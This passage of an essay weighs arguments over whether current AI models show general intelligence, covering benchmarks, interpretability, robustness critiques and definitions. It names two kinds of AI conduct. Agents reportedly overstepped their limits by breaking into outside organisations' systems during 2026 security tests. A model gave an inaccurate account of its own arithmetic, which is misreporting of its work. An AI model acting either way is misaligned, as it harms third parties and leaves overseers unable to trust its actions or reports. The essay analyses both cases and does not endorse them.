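- judging which problems are worth solving
- being answerable to others
- changing as a result of the work

The standard doesn't require the systems to share an algorithm or material, so it doesn't exclude machines from the start. Richardson and colleagues conclude that AI agents implement some of these features and only display others, and that no agent frames the problem it is solving.

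It isn't clear that general intelligence requires all seven features. A mathematician who immediately sees the answer to a new problem hasn't failed or revised anything, but she doesn't seem less intelligent than a colleague who needed ten attempts. Richardson and colleagues could reply that she made her failed attempts years ago, while she was learning. But a model's training also involves correcting a huge number of errors, and they accept that reinforcement learning follows the same cycle. The features aren't sufficient for general intelligence either, because honeybee swarms and slime moulds go through versions of the cycle.

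Their discussion of the model Centaur is more useful to a critic. Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained it on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models that researchers had designed for those tasks. But when other researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still matched the original choices. People had needed to understand the instructions, but Centaur apparently wasn't using their meaning. The researchers inferred this from its behaviour alone, so a critic who cares about mechanism can learn something about how a system works from well-chosen behavioural tests.

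A model's own account of its reasoning is a less reliable guide. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer, while another found the last digit using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. This stored fact is a tiny look-up table, and most adults rely on something similar. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. People also give wrong accounts of how they think, so this isn't a sign that the model lacks intelligence, but both critics and enthusiasts should check a model's explanations before relying on them.

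### Robustness, generalisation and reliability

Gary Marcus and two colleagues accept that models perform well on tests but deny that this amounts to general intelligence. They published a short reply in *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives a longer version of the argument. Marcus and his colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who claim to see it today have weakened the definition. By the original standard, they say, current systems are still brittle, unreliable and dependent on people.

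They are right about the early emphasis on variety, but the original standard is less definite than they suggest. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence as

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's average performance in a given environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. The formula gives each agent a score but sets no threshold for passing. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding *K*.

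In early 2026, they wrote that models struggle with unfamiliar situations and long chains of reasoning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 that September show that this is no longer true in general, although the harness affected its score, which fits their complaint that models depend on people.

They also play down the proofs that models had found for some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that the models mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed unsolved because few people had worked on them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. Mondaq's *Special Edition* notes that the proof had not yet passed peer review. If the proof is correct, a lack of attention can't explain why the problem had stayed unsolved, because it is one of seven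 with a million-dollar prize. The model may still have recombined known techniques, as most human mathematicians do.

Some of the economic evidence is weaker than they make it sound. They cite Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues for the claim that the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs. That study estimated how many tasks a language model could help people do much faster, which was about 15% for a model alone and around half with additional software. It didn't test systems at work. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast. Finally, they cite a finding that few firms profit much from AI, but profits depend on many things besides intelligence, and a firm can lose money on an intelligent new employee if it gives him the wrong work.

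A 2025 study of news sources provides better support. Language models often agreed with people about which sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Because the study predates current models, researchers would need to repeat it with them. If they still give confident answers in these cases, they lack something that matters a great deal for practical reasoning. That would be a reason to doubt that they have reached the expert level, though many people are overconfident too.

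Finally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack persistent goals. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, in incidents that Mondaq calls "containment failures". The agents pursued a goal further than anyone had intended. But the tests had given them that goal, so the incidents don't show that the agents could choose their own goals.

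### Concept, evidence and the human standard

Some of these disagreements are about the evidence and would disappear if everyone knew exactly how a model worked and what it could do. We would then know whether its skills carry over to new situations and whether it had practised on similar tests. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues, for example, that benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so higher scores can't show that a model has it. Better tests could partly answer this objection, but people would first have to agree on what intelligence needs.

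Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts about the models, because they are about the concept of intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't matter if models learn from far more data than children do, since a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who took a year. The two masters are equally skilled at chess, but on François Chollet's definition of intelligence, the faster learner is more intelligent.

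Chen and his co-authors also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it only sent us radio messages, and that communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Will Conner replies at Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body, and that the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. In City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève considers a test that gives more weight to acting in the world. Bai Tongdong distinguishes being good at a task from choosing which tasks are worth doing, and says that AlphaGo never decided that Go mattered.

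*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, suggests that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to the Comment's question is yes in one sense and no in another. This could well be right about language models, but a calculator has so few of these abilities that the answer for it is no in any ordinary sense.

A third group of disagreements concerns what we expect of people. Chen and his co-authors respond to the criticism that models make things up by noting that people have false memories and assert them confidently. This answers the objection that an intelligent system would never invent facts. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies that models make completely different kinds of mistake. Another commenter at Daily Nous says that a professor can tell you roughly which parts of her answer might be wrong, while a model's errors are "completely unpredictable".

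That last claim is partly testable, and it is too strong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and his colleagues at Anthropic asked large models to estimate the chance that their own answers were right. The estimates were fairly accurate on many kinds of question, but less so on unfamiliar tasks. A critic could ask people to make the same estimates on the same questions. If people did much better, pointing out that they also misremember would no longer be a good defense of the models.

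Chen and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply to these critics. More people have since taken Chen's side, though with less argument. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, test or standard of evidence. Both run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI, which is a reason to ask for their evidence.

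Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq, whose columnist distinguishes several thresholds that people confuse. The columnist thinks AI has met the threshold for reasoning and using knowledge but is far from the one for acting effectively in the world. People with different thresholds in mind can therefore disagree about whether AGI is here without disagreeing about Astra. Brockman could be right that the term is fuzzy and that Astra is a clear case of it, but he would have to show that Astra qualifies under the stricter meanings too.
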